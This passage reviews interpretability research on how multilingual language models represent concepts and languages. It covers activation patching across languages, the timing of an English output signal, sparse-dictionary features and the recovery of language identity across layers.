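This result is compatible with two hypotheses. The state for "Buch" might be the sum of a concept and a language, which the model can use separately. Or it might represent the German word as a single unit, in which case the model needs a different translation mechanism for each pair of languages.

Averaging can distinguish between them. The researchers averaged the states for one concept over five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and different output languages. If concept and language are separate, the average is

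$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

where $z_{\text{book}}$ is the part for the concept and $z_{\ell_i}$ the part for each input language. The concept keeps its full strength and only the languages blend. If the two are inseparable, the average is a mixture of five different word representations, and the probability of 书 should fall.

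The probability rose instead, and the same improvement appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The improvement cannot come just from averaging out the influence of the example words, because the probability didn't increase when the researchers averaged five prompts with different examples but the same two languages. They compare the gain to a majority vote, in which the other four languages can compensate if the model represents a word poorly in one.

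Separate mechanisms for each language could in principle also all raise the probability of the same Chinese word. But each would receive only a fifth of its usual input, so it would be surprising if together they did better than one mechanism with its full input.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the model uses English as a pivot. None of these prompts contained English, but a model that converted all five words into "book" internally would also produce five similar states that average well. Comparing the average with an English source prompt alone would be more informative, because adding other languages should bring no improvement if the common form is English.

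Dumas and colleagues also checked whether the averaged states work outside translation. They inserted these states into prompts that ask for a definition and compared the model's answers with dictionary definitions. The answers were about as good as those to ordinary prompts containing the word, or slightly better. States from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well. All the concepts were simple things you can picture. The researchers did not test words that have no direct equivalent in most languages, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

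### A different order for facts

Whether language or concept comes first depends on what counts as the concept. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to prompts such as "France's capital is", which have a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an answer (Paris). They copied the last token's state from English prompts into prompts in other languages.

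In the two models without a separate encoder, XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the last token first. When a state from the middle layers of "France's capital is" replaced the one in "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("the official language of France is"), the model often answered "París", in Spanish, so the copied state had changed the relation but not the language. States from slightly later layers also carried the language. They made the model answer "Berlin", in its English spelling, when copied into "La capital de Alemania es" ("the capital of Germany is"). States from still later layers contained the answer itself, so the model answered "Paris" whatever the other prompt asked.

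Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their own order, but in both results the content of the answer comes last, after the output language. The difference is that the model must also work out a relation for factual prompts, whereas both prompts in the translation experiment require the same operation.

The "Berlin" result is further evidence that languages share representations. The model combined a question from an English run with a subject from a Spanish one, so it must represent "Alemania" in a form that works with the English question. Fierro and colleagues conclude that subjects and relations are largely independent of language, while the final step of retrieving the answer is language-specific. In the third model, mT5, which has a separate encoder, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, so the experiment could not separate them.

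### A good translation beside a bad one

A copied state contains more than the concept researchers hope to transfer. Copying it may also help because it comes from a run that is better at the task, or because it promotes the right output language. Qian and Scherrer designed their experiments to separate these effects.

The researchers used sentences that exist in many languages and looked for ones that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Gemma 3 4B, for example, translated 550 sentences well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying in this direction shows whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Showing that it is necessary requires copying a state from the failing run into the successful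 one.

There were 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven, both directions had the same target language, so an improvement could only come from content. In nine they had the same source language but different targets, and in six they shared neither. Each prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers changed a single vector, at the colon, and only while the model produced its first token. They compared four kinds of donor:

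| Donor | What goes into the failing run | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | the successful state for the same sentence | content together with everything else |
| Shuffled | the successful state for another sentence | language and task, with the wrong content |
| Mean | the average of all successful states, rescaled to normal length | what successful runs have in common |
| Mean difference | the failing state plus a fixed direction | whether one direction is enough |

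The fixed direction is the average successful state minus the average failing state:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \left(\bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{success}} - \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

Only the matched donor contains information about the particular sentence.

### English at layer 16 and content at layer 17

In six pairs, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language, such as Chinese. Before layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers, patching did almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors began to switch the output to English. The table shows how much closer the output came to the correct English translation, measured in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for shared words and letter sequences:

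| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | +8.0 | +28.5 |
| Shuffled | +7.8 | +28.5 |
| Mean | +5.8 | +31.8 |
| Mean difference | +6.7 | +29.4 |

A layer 16 state from an unrelated sentence changed the output language exactly as well as one from the right sentence. The output was still a translation of the original sentence, because the model had access to that sentence in the prompt. In these six pairs, 68 to 94% of outputs were in English.

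Content transferred one layer later. In the pairs with the same target language, the matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.43 points at layer 16. At layer 17, the matched donor improved translations by 1.79 points, while the shuffled one made them 2.35 points worse. The gain is small partly because the output was already in the right language. Another reason is that the patch acts only at one position and on the first token, and the model translates the rest from a source sentence that it still represents poorly.

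Qian and Scherrer repeated the test with multiple-choice questions about short passages, using 943 cases that the model had got right in one language and wrong in another. Without a patch, accuracy was 0.10, because they had selected questions that the model gets wrong. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, whereas it levelled off at 0.26 with the shuffled donor and 0.24 with the mean. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so a rise to that level means only that the patch had disrupted the wrong answers.

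This is the clearest result on timing, but it is weaker evidence for shared concepts. The model answers with a letter from A to D, and these letters are the same in every language, so the patch at layer 17 may transfer only the letter "C". The result shows when the answer is present at the end of the prompt, not whether the model represents the passage the same way in Norwegian and English. The translation results don't have this problem, but their effect is much smaller.

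### Other target languages at layer 24

If the successful run's target was a language such as Russian or Hindi, the output mostly switched at layers 22 to 24, and much less often. The peak share of outputs that switched depended on how different the two target languages were:

| Failing target | Successful target | Outputs that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
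| Norwegian Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

The layer numbers come only from outputs that switched, so for the last two pairs they are based on a small minority of cases. Logit lens results independently support them. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a combined probability of at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Chinese characters also became more likely at layer 24.

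The early move to Italian in Llama-2 may be compatible with these late switches. Qian and Scherrer found that well-resourced languages in Latin script, a group that Italian fits, behave like English and switch at layers 15 to 17. German was the only such target besides English in their successful runs. The early signal may therefore be less specific to English than the term "English default" suggests, although most of the pairs that show it involve English.

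### The same order in Qwen and Llama

The experiment gave the same sequence in two larger models, with the changes at different depths:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
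| Reading accuracy at the last layer, shuffled | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In Llama, the stages were less distinct. The switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and at layer 13 the matched donor already had an advantage of 0.74 points over the shuffled one. That is under 2% of the total effect at layer 13, compared with 13% at layer 14. The values for the specific target language come from only two comparisons, Nynorsk versus Swedish and Ukrainian versus Russian, so they are the least certain in the table.

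### A direction that the dictionary misses

Because the mean difference works for every sentence, the switch to English behaves like a single direction in the hidden state. A sparse dictionary might therefore have a feature for it, or at least a small group of features, so Qian and Scherrer looked for them in Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries of 262,000 features.

They first measured how much of the direction $r$ the most relevant features can reproduce. If the columns of $X_k$ are the directions of the top $k$ features, the best combination of them captures the share

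$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \lVert r - X_k\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

With 50 features, this share was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. So the features describe the direction worst in the layers where it switches the output. Doubling the number of features raised the share at layer 15 only to 0.54.

The researchers then tried to switch the output language to English using features. They checked by hand that each feature matched its language, then removed features for the failing run's language, added features for English, or did both. Even at four times the normal strength, these changes left 0 to 5% of outputs in English, the same as with no change. Using whole states or the mean difference instead put 76 to 97% of outputs into English.

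This doesn't rule out a combination of features that works. An $R^2$ of 0.54 means the best combination of 50 features makes an angle of about 43 degrees with the full direction, so it might still switch some outputs after rescaling. Testing that combination would be fairer than testing the three to seven features per layer that passed the manual check.

For related target languages, the result was reversed. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing them did not switch the language. Copying the whole state switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, compared with 0 to 3% without a patch, so there was little effect for the features to reproduce. By this depth, the choice between two related languages may depend on other token positions or on several layers at once. Late features did switch the output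 language in small models trained on chosen mixtures of languages, so the negative result may not hold in other models.

### What reconstruction error allows one to conclude

These mismatches weaken two common inferences from dictionaries. Two runs whose features overlap almost completely may still differ in a signal that determines the output language. And even if a feature clearly separates two languages, the model may not use it at the position where researchers found it.

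The dictionary does capture enough sentence content to affect the result. Qian and Scherrer subtracted sentence-specific features from the copied states and kept those active in at least 90% of runs. This raised the score for switching to English by 4.60 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Sentence-specific features therefore become important at the same layer where the matched donor starts to outperform the shuffled one. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at every layer, so the result depends on which features are removed.

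Gemma Scope 2 reconstructed the hidden states with a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect copy. Even at this fidelity, the reconstruction can lose much of a small signal. For example, if a hidden state has a length of 100 and the fidelity is 0.94, the error has a length of 6. If the English direction has a length of 12, the error could contain half of it.

Fidelity was 0.45 to 0.73 for the Qwen dictionary and 0.26 to 0.55 for the Llama one. Features again failed to switch Qwen's output to English, but this is weak evidence because the dictionary missed so much of the model's state. For Llama, the researchers found no feature that belonged to only one language and did not run the test. The patching results hold in all three models, but the mismatch between patching and features is well supported only in Gemma.

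Other work shows that features can control the output language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features that are active on nearly every sentence in a language but not on sequences of random tokens. The second condition removes features for punctuation and other general properties of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained. These features came from the same Llama Scope family of dictionaries that Qian and Scherrer found so inaccurate, so a dictionary with low overall fidelity can still contain useful features for particular languages.

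Wong and colleagues used these features to steer translations from English into 12 languages, with prompts that did not name the target language. They scored the results by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by their translation quality. For Gemma 3 4B, steering with the features raised the score from 2.6 to 26.6, slightly above the 23.9 from steering with a difference of average hidden states. On two of the three test sets, one or two features at layer 19 were enough. Unlike Qian and Scherrer, Wong and colleagues intervened at every generated token, not only the first, and always steered away from English.

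English was also the exception in their search, with fewer language-specific features than the other languages and a top feature that was barely active. Removing these features hardly affected the model's predictions of English text. They suggest that the model's representation of English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. This would help explain why Qian and Scherrer could not assemble an English switch from a few dictionary entries.

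The text used to train a dictionary also affects how well it steers. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compared dictionaries trained on English with otherwise identical ones trained on many languages, using 2.1 billion Wikipedia tokens for each. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual dictionaries gave better control of the output language and better translations. A different dictionary might therefore represent the English signal with fewer features. It would suggest that the signal itself is not sparse only if several dictionaries that reconstruct activations well all failed to do this.

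### Is an English default the same as thinking in English?

The English signal that comes before the content affects which language the model writes in. It is the same for every sentence, so it cannot contain an English version of the sentence being translated. The signal therefore does not show that models think in English, which would require the content itself to be in an English form.

The order also applies only to the last token. The source sentence comes earlier in the prompt, and the model may have computed its meaning there many layers before layer 17. In Llama-2, for instance, the concept was already available at the word "Buch" before it reached the last token. "Content at layer 17" therefore refers only to when the content becomes usable at the last token.

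Calling the signal a default is also problematic. If every run contained the same English signal at layer 16, copying it from one run to another would change nothing. The switch works because the state in a prompt that ends with "English:" already differs from the state in one that ends with "Chinese:". The experiment therefore shows an early distinction between English and certain other languages. A default would explain why the other languages need a later step to select them and English does not, but it is an interpretation of the patching results, which do not show it directly.

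The logit lens gives some evidence for a real default. While Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 at layer 33. The model was supposed to write only Nynorsk, but the English source sentence may have raised these probabilities. Translating from Chinese into Nynorsk would be a better test.

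Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, removed the language signal instead of copying it. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, Srivastav found the direction $d$ that best separates English from Chinese states and set each state's position along it to the average of the two languages:

$$h \leftarrow h - \left((h - \mu)\cdot d\right) d$$

where $\mu$ is the average state. With Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters in the model's answers were normally Chinese. Removing the signal in early or middle layers left this unchanged, but removing it in the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%, and most answers shifted to English. Llama-3.2-1B responded similarly. A state halfway between the two languages thus tended to produce English, as expected if English is the default. But this default operates at the very end of the network, where interventions can easily disrupt a model. Steering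 the last layer along the same direction often led to repetitive text.

A preference for English output could explain several findings that seemed to support the idea that models think in English. Schut and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B tended to answer in English when they mixed an English hidden state with a German one. A default output language would produce this result even if the fact were stored in a language-neutral form. The preference might also explain part of the disagreement that Bayazit and colleagues found between the raw logit lens and their Gaussian method. A small push towards English words could change the lens's top predictions while the hidden state as a whole still resembled other states in the language of the question.

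These results do not rule out that a model represents individual words in English before producing them in the target language. Between layers 17 and 24, Gemma's last token already encodes the content but apparently not yet a specific target language, and English words are most likely in the same layers. To test whether these words are a necessary step, researchers would have to remove the English word for the concept in these layers, using prompts without any English, and check whether the translation still succeeds. As a control, they would need to remove the word for the same concept in a third language.

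## Language identity in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B

A model that takes the concept of a book from a German prompt and writes it in Chinese has to keep track of languages as well as concepts. In four experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, Martins and Dunn could recover the language of a text from every layer. They used this result in October 2026 to challenge the many accounts that place language information in the first and last layers and describe the middle layers as independent of language.

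For each text and layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens into one vector. They then standardised the vectors, which normally means rescaling each coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

### Parallel sentences in three languages

The first experiment used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Martins and Dunn averaged all vectors in a language to get its centroid, then measured the cosine distance from each sentence to the three centroids. If a layer were independent of language, they argue, a sentence and its translations should be equally far from each centroid. Instead, nearly every sentence was nearest to its own language's centroid. The table gives the percentages for five of the layers:

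| Layer of 16 | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| 12 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 16 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With transcripts of TED talks, the values ranged from 92% to almost 100%. The lowest were in layers 2 and 3, not in the middle of the model.

### Strings that are both Portuguese and Spanish

"Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such strings and compared them with the centroids from the parliamentary sentences. These are the percentages nearest to each centroid:

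| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 98.6 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 32.4 | 67.6 |

They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish from layer 4 onwards. That holds for most of the later layers, but in layer 8 most strings were closer to Portuguese. In layer 15 all of them were closest to French, although none could be French. Even when a Portuguese sentence preceded them, at least 97% were nearest to the French centroid in layers 14 to 16. Parliamentary sentences are probably much longer than these strings, and length affects averaged vectors. The centroids may therefore be a poor reference for short texts, which makes the lean towards Spanish uncertain.

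The third experiment placed a sentence in an unambiguous language before each string and averaged only the string's hidden states. The string's tokens were identical in every version, but their vectors moved towards the language of the added sentence. So the language identity in these vectors comes from context as well as from the tokens themselves.

Portuguese context moved the strings' vectors further than Spanish context did, which Martins and Dunn take as more evidence that the strings start out closer to Spanish. But some of the difference could come from content, because the added sentences were not translations of each other. In the paper's examples, the Spanish and French sentences mean "there's no way out", while the Portuguese one is about informing somebody yesterday. The vectors also moved less in the first and last layers, which Martins and Dunn attribute to stronger language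 information there. A simpler explanation for layer 1 is that attention has had only one chance to bring in the context.

### A classifier for 200 languages

For the fourth experiment, Martins and Dunn trained a classifier on each layer to identify a sentence's language, using about a million sentences in some 200 languages. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. The average F1 was 0.91 in layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.90 in all later layers, whereas random guessing would give about 0.005. Spanish was slightly easier to identify in the middle layers (0.97) than in the first (0.93).

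Thai scored 0.99 or more throughout, helped by a script that no other language in the data uses. Hindi shares its script with several of the other languages and scored only 0.74 to 0.77.

Other models give similar results. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, tested six models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on five languages. They used the hidden state of the last token, so their results do not depend on averaging over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from chance (20%) before the first layer to 99.8% after it. Averages across layers and languages ranged from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper's summary gives an overall figure of 99.8%.

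How clearly languages separate varies between models. Using their Gaussian method, Bayazit and colleagues could confidently assign OLMo-2's hidden states to one language in nearly every layer, but in Apertus-8B confidence stayed low until the late layers.

### Two dogs and two cats

An invented example with three coordinates shows what follows from the centroid result. The first two coordinates stand for meaning and the third for language:

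| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, −1) |
| Cat | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, −1) |

The vectors for the two dogs have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while those for the English dog and the English cat have a similarity of only 1/10 = 0.1. Similarity here depends mostly on meaning, but a classifier would still identify the language correctly every time from the third coordinate.

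The centroids are (1.5, 1.5, 1) for English and (1.5, 1.5, −1) for French. The English dog vector has a similarity of 0.74 to the English centroid and 0.47 to the French one, and the other three vectors are also closest to their own language's centroid. The score is therefore 100%, even though language accounts for only 18% of the variance.

Parallel sentences make this outcome likely. If each vector is again the sum of a meaning part $m_i$ and a language part $\ell_k$, the centroid of language $k$ is

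$$c_k = \bar{m} + \ell_k$$

Every centroid $c_k$ is computed from the same sentences, so the centroids share the same average meaning $\bar{m}$ and differ only in language. Finding the nearest centroid therefore tests for language, however strongly the model represents meaning.

Standardising the coordinates can make language look even more important, because it gives the small language coordinate the same weight as the larger ones. In the example, the English dog becomes (1, −1, 1) and the French dog becomes (1, −1, −1). Their similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.33, and language now accounts for a third of the variance.

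The centroid result therefore shows that the middle layers contain information about language, but it does not rule out shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn accept. They also state that language is the major factor organising the space, but the centroids cannot show this.

### Translation against same-language sentence

A more direct test would measure whether a sentence is more similar to its translation or to an unrelated sentence in its own language. In the example, the similarity is 0.8 for the translation and 0.1 for the unrelated sentence. If language were the main organising factor, the unrelated sentence should usually be the more similar one.

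The paper describes its percentages roughly as showing that Portuguese sentences are closer to other Portuguese sentences than to their translations. But the tables report only distances to centroids, so it remains unknown whether this is true in Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment already included the parallel sentences needed to test it.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, give a formula for when the translation wins. They build a vector from a concept part $z_c$ of length 1 and a language part $u_\ell$ of length $r$, in separate dimensions. The similarity between translations is then

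$$\frac{1 + r^2 \cos(u_\ell, u_m)}{1 + r^2}$$

and the similarity between two concepts in one language is

$$\frac{\cos(z_c, z_{c'}) + r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

The dogs and cats correspond to $r = 1/3$, with opposite language parts and unrelated concepts, which again gives 0.8 and 0.1. In general, the translation is closer if

$$1 - \cos(z_c, z_{c'}) > r^2\left(1 - \cos(u_\ell, u_m)\right)$$

The test is harder to pass when the concepts are similar or the language part is long. "Dog" and "wolf" might fail it in a space where "dog" and "photosynthesis" pass easily. The unrelated sentences should therefore include some on similar topics.

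The closest existing experiment on layers is in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025). It used averaged sentence vectors from XLM-R, a 12-layer encoder, and covered 630 language pairs. For English and French, for example, the language test checks whether an English sentence is closer to a different English sentence than to that second sentence's French translation. The meaning test checks whether the English sentence is closer to its own French translation than to another French sentence.

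Average scores on both tests were above chance (50%) throughout training. In the fully trained model, language scores were highest in the lower layers, declined with depth and rose again in the last layer. Meaning scores rose quickly and stayed high until a slight drop at the end. Layers with higher meaning scores tended to have lower language scores (rank correlation −0.66), but both scores can be high at once, and both would be perfect in the dogs and cats example.

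Neither test compares a sentence's similarity to its translation with its similarity to a different sentence in the same language. Ng's comparison of recent open models did, and the translation was only slightly more similar.

### Separate subspaces in theory and in trained models

If language identity has its own dimensions, separate from meaning, a model can represent more languages without losing shared meaning. Bafna and colleagues prove that the number of extra dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. They calculate that 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages, with every word still closer to its translations than to words for any other concept.

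The small encoders they trained, with four layers and up to 100 languages, did not use this solution. In the one setting where they could check how compactly a successful model stored language, the differences between translations took up as much as half of the available dimensions. The directions for language also overlapped considerably with those for concepts. The clean third coordinate in the example is an idealisation, though the researchers call these results preliminary, and larger models may separate language from concepts better.

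In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each layer, they found the ten directions that best distinguish the languages' average hidden states. These directions accounted for the smallest share of the difference between translations of a problem, only 24 to 45%, at layers 51% to 67% of the way through, depending on the model. The rest of the difference can include wording and tokenisation as well as language identity.

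Plots can hide such information entirely. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* plots Llama-3-8B's hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation to illustrate its account of a shared middle space. If the dogs and cats were plotted along their single direction of greatest variation, the English and French versions would coincide exactly, even though the third coordinate would still identify the language perfectly.

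### Present in the hidden state, and used by the model

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of whether a model uses a property that a classifier can read from its hidden states. The test removes the property and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. It showed that a property can be easy for a classifier to read and still not matter for the prediction. The removal has to be precise, because damage to other information may also worsen predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer removal methods gave more reliable results than the original.

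Models use some of the language information in their hidden states. *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) pushed hidden states in two encoders towards another language. This made words of that language more likely, but did not specifically favour translations of the right word. In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues made predictions in one language worse by suppressing that language's features. Patching experiments in other models show that a hidden state can determine the output language, but only at certain layers. It is still unclear whether the middle layers need language information for anything besides choosing the output language.

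Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested this on reasoning. They divided the average hidden states of 11 languages into one shared direction and a subspace $M_s$ for the differences between languages, then removed some of the language part:

$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, P_s h$$

Here $P_s h$ is the part of the hidden state that lies in $M_s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove. In the main experiment, they weakened this part in the middle layers and strengthened it again in higher ones. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Removing the language part in the upper layers made the models much worse at answering in the language of the question.

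If the middle layers needed the full language signal to reason, accuracy should have fallen. The small gains are less certain. According to Punglia and colleagues, the code Zhao and colleagues released chooses the strength separately for each language based on the resulting scores, though that code may not be the exact version behind the published numbers. Choosing the best of several settings on the same questions would produce some improvement by chance.

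Strong removal also had a side effect: hidden states for other languages moved towards the English ones, and the models increasingly answered in English. Punglia and colleagues therefore counted an answer as fully successful only if it was both correct and in the language of the question. They tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, each with the same settings for all languages. The table shows the baseline, the version with the most correct answers and the version with the most fully successful ones, in percent:

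| Directions changed | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten, at half the standard dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One, at the standard dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The largest gain in accuracy came with a loss of almost nine points in fully successful answers. Changing a single direction increased fully successful answers by 1.60 points, but the researchers chose this version using the same questions they used to evaluate it.

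In a separate test, Punglia and colleagues removed all ten language directions from a layer. In three of the four models, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original hidden states fell to 24–36% on the altered ones. But a new classifier trained on the altered states was still right more than 99.7% of the time. Deleting one coordinate would erase the language completely in the dog and cat example, while real models evidently spread it over many more directions. A model that still reasons well after such a removal may be relying on the language information that remains, so none of these interventions shows what happens when a model has none.

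Changing the prompt can also raise accuracy, without altering hidden states directly. Punglia and colleagues left the mathematics problem in its original language but gave the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.78 points, but the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 64.71 points. For GLM-Z1-9B, they added an instruction to answer in the problem's language. Compared with a prompt entirely in that language, accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and the share of answers in the problem's language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%. So English context can help this model solve a problem without making it answer in English.
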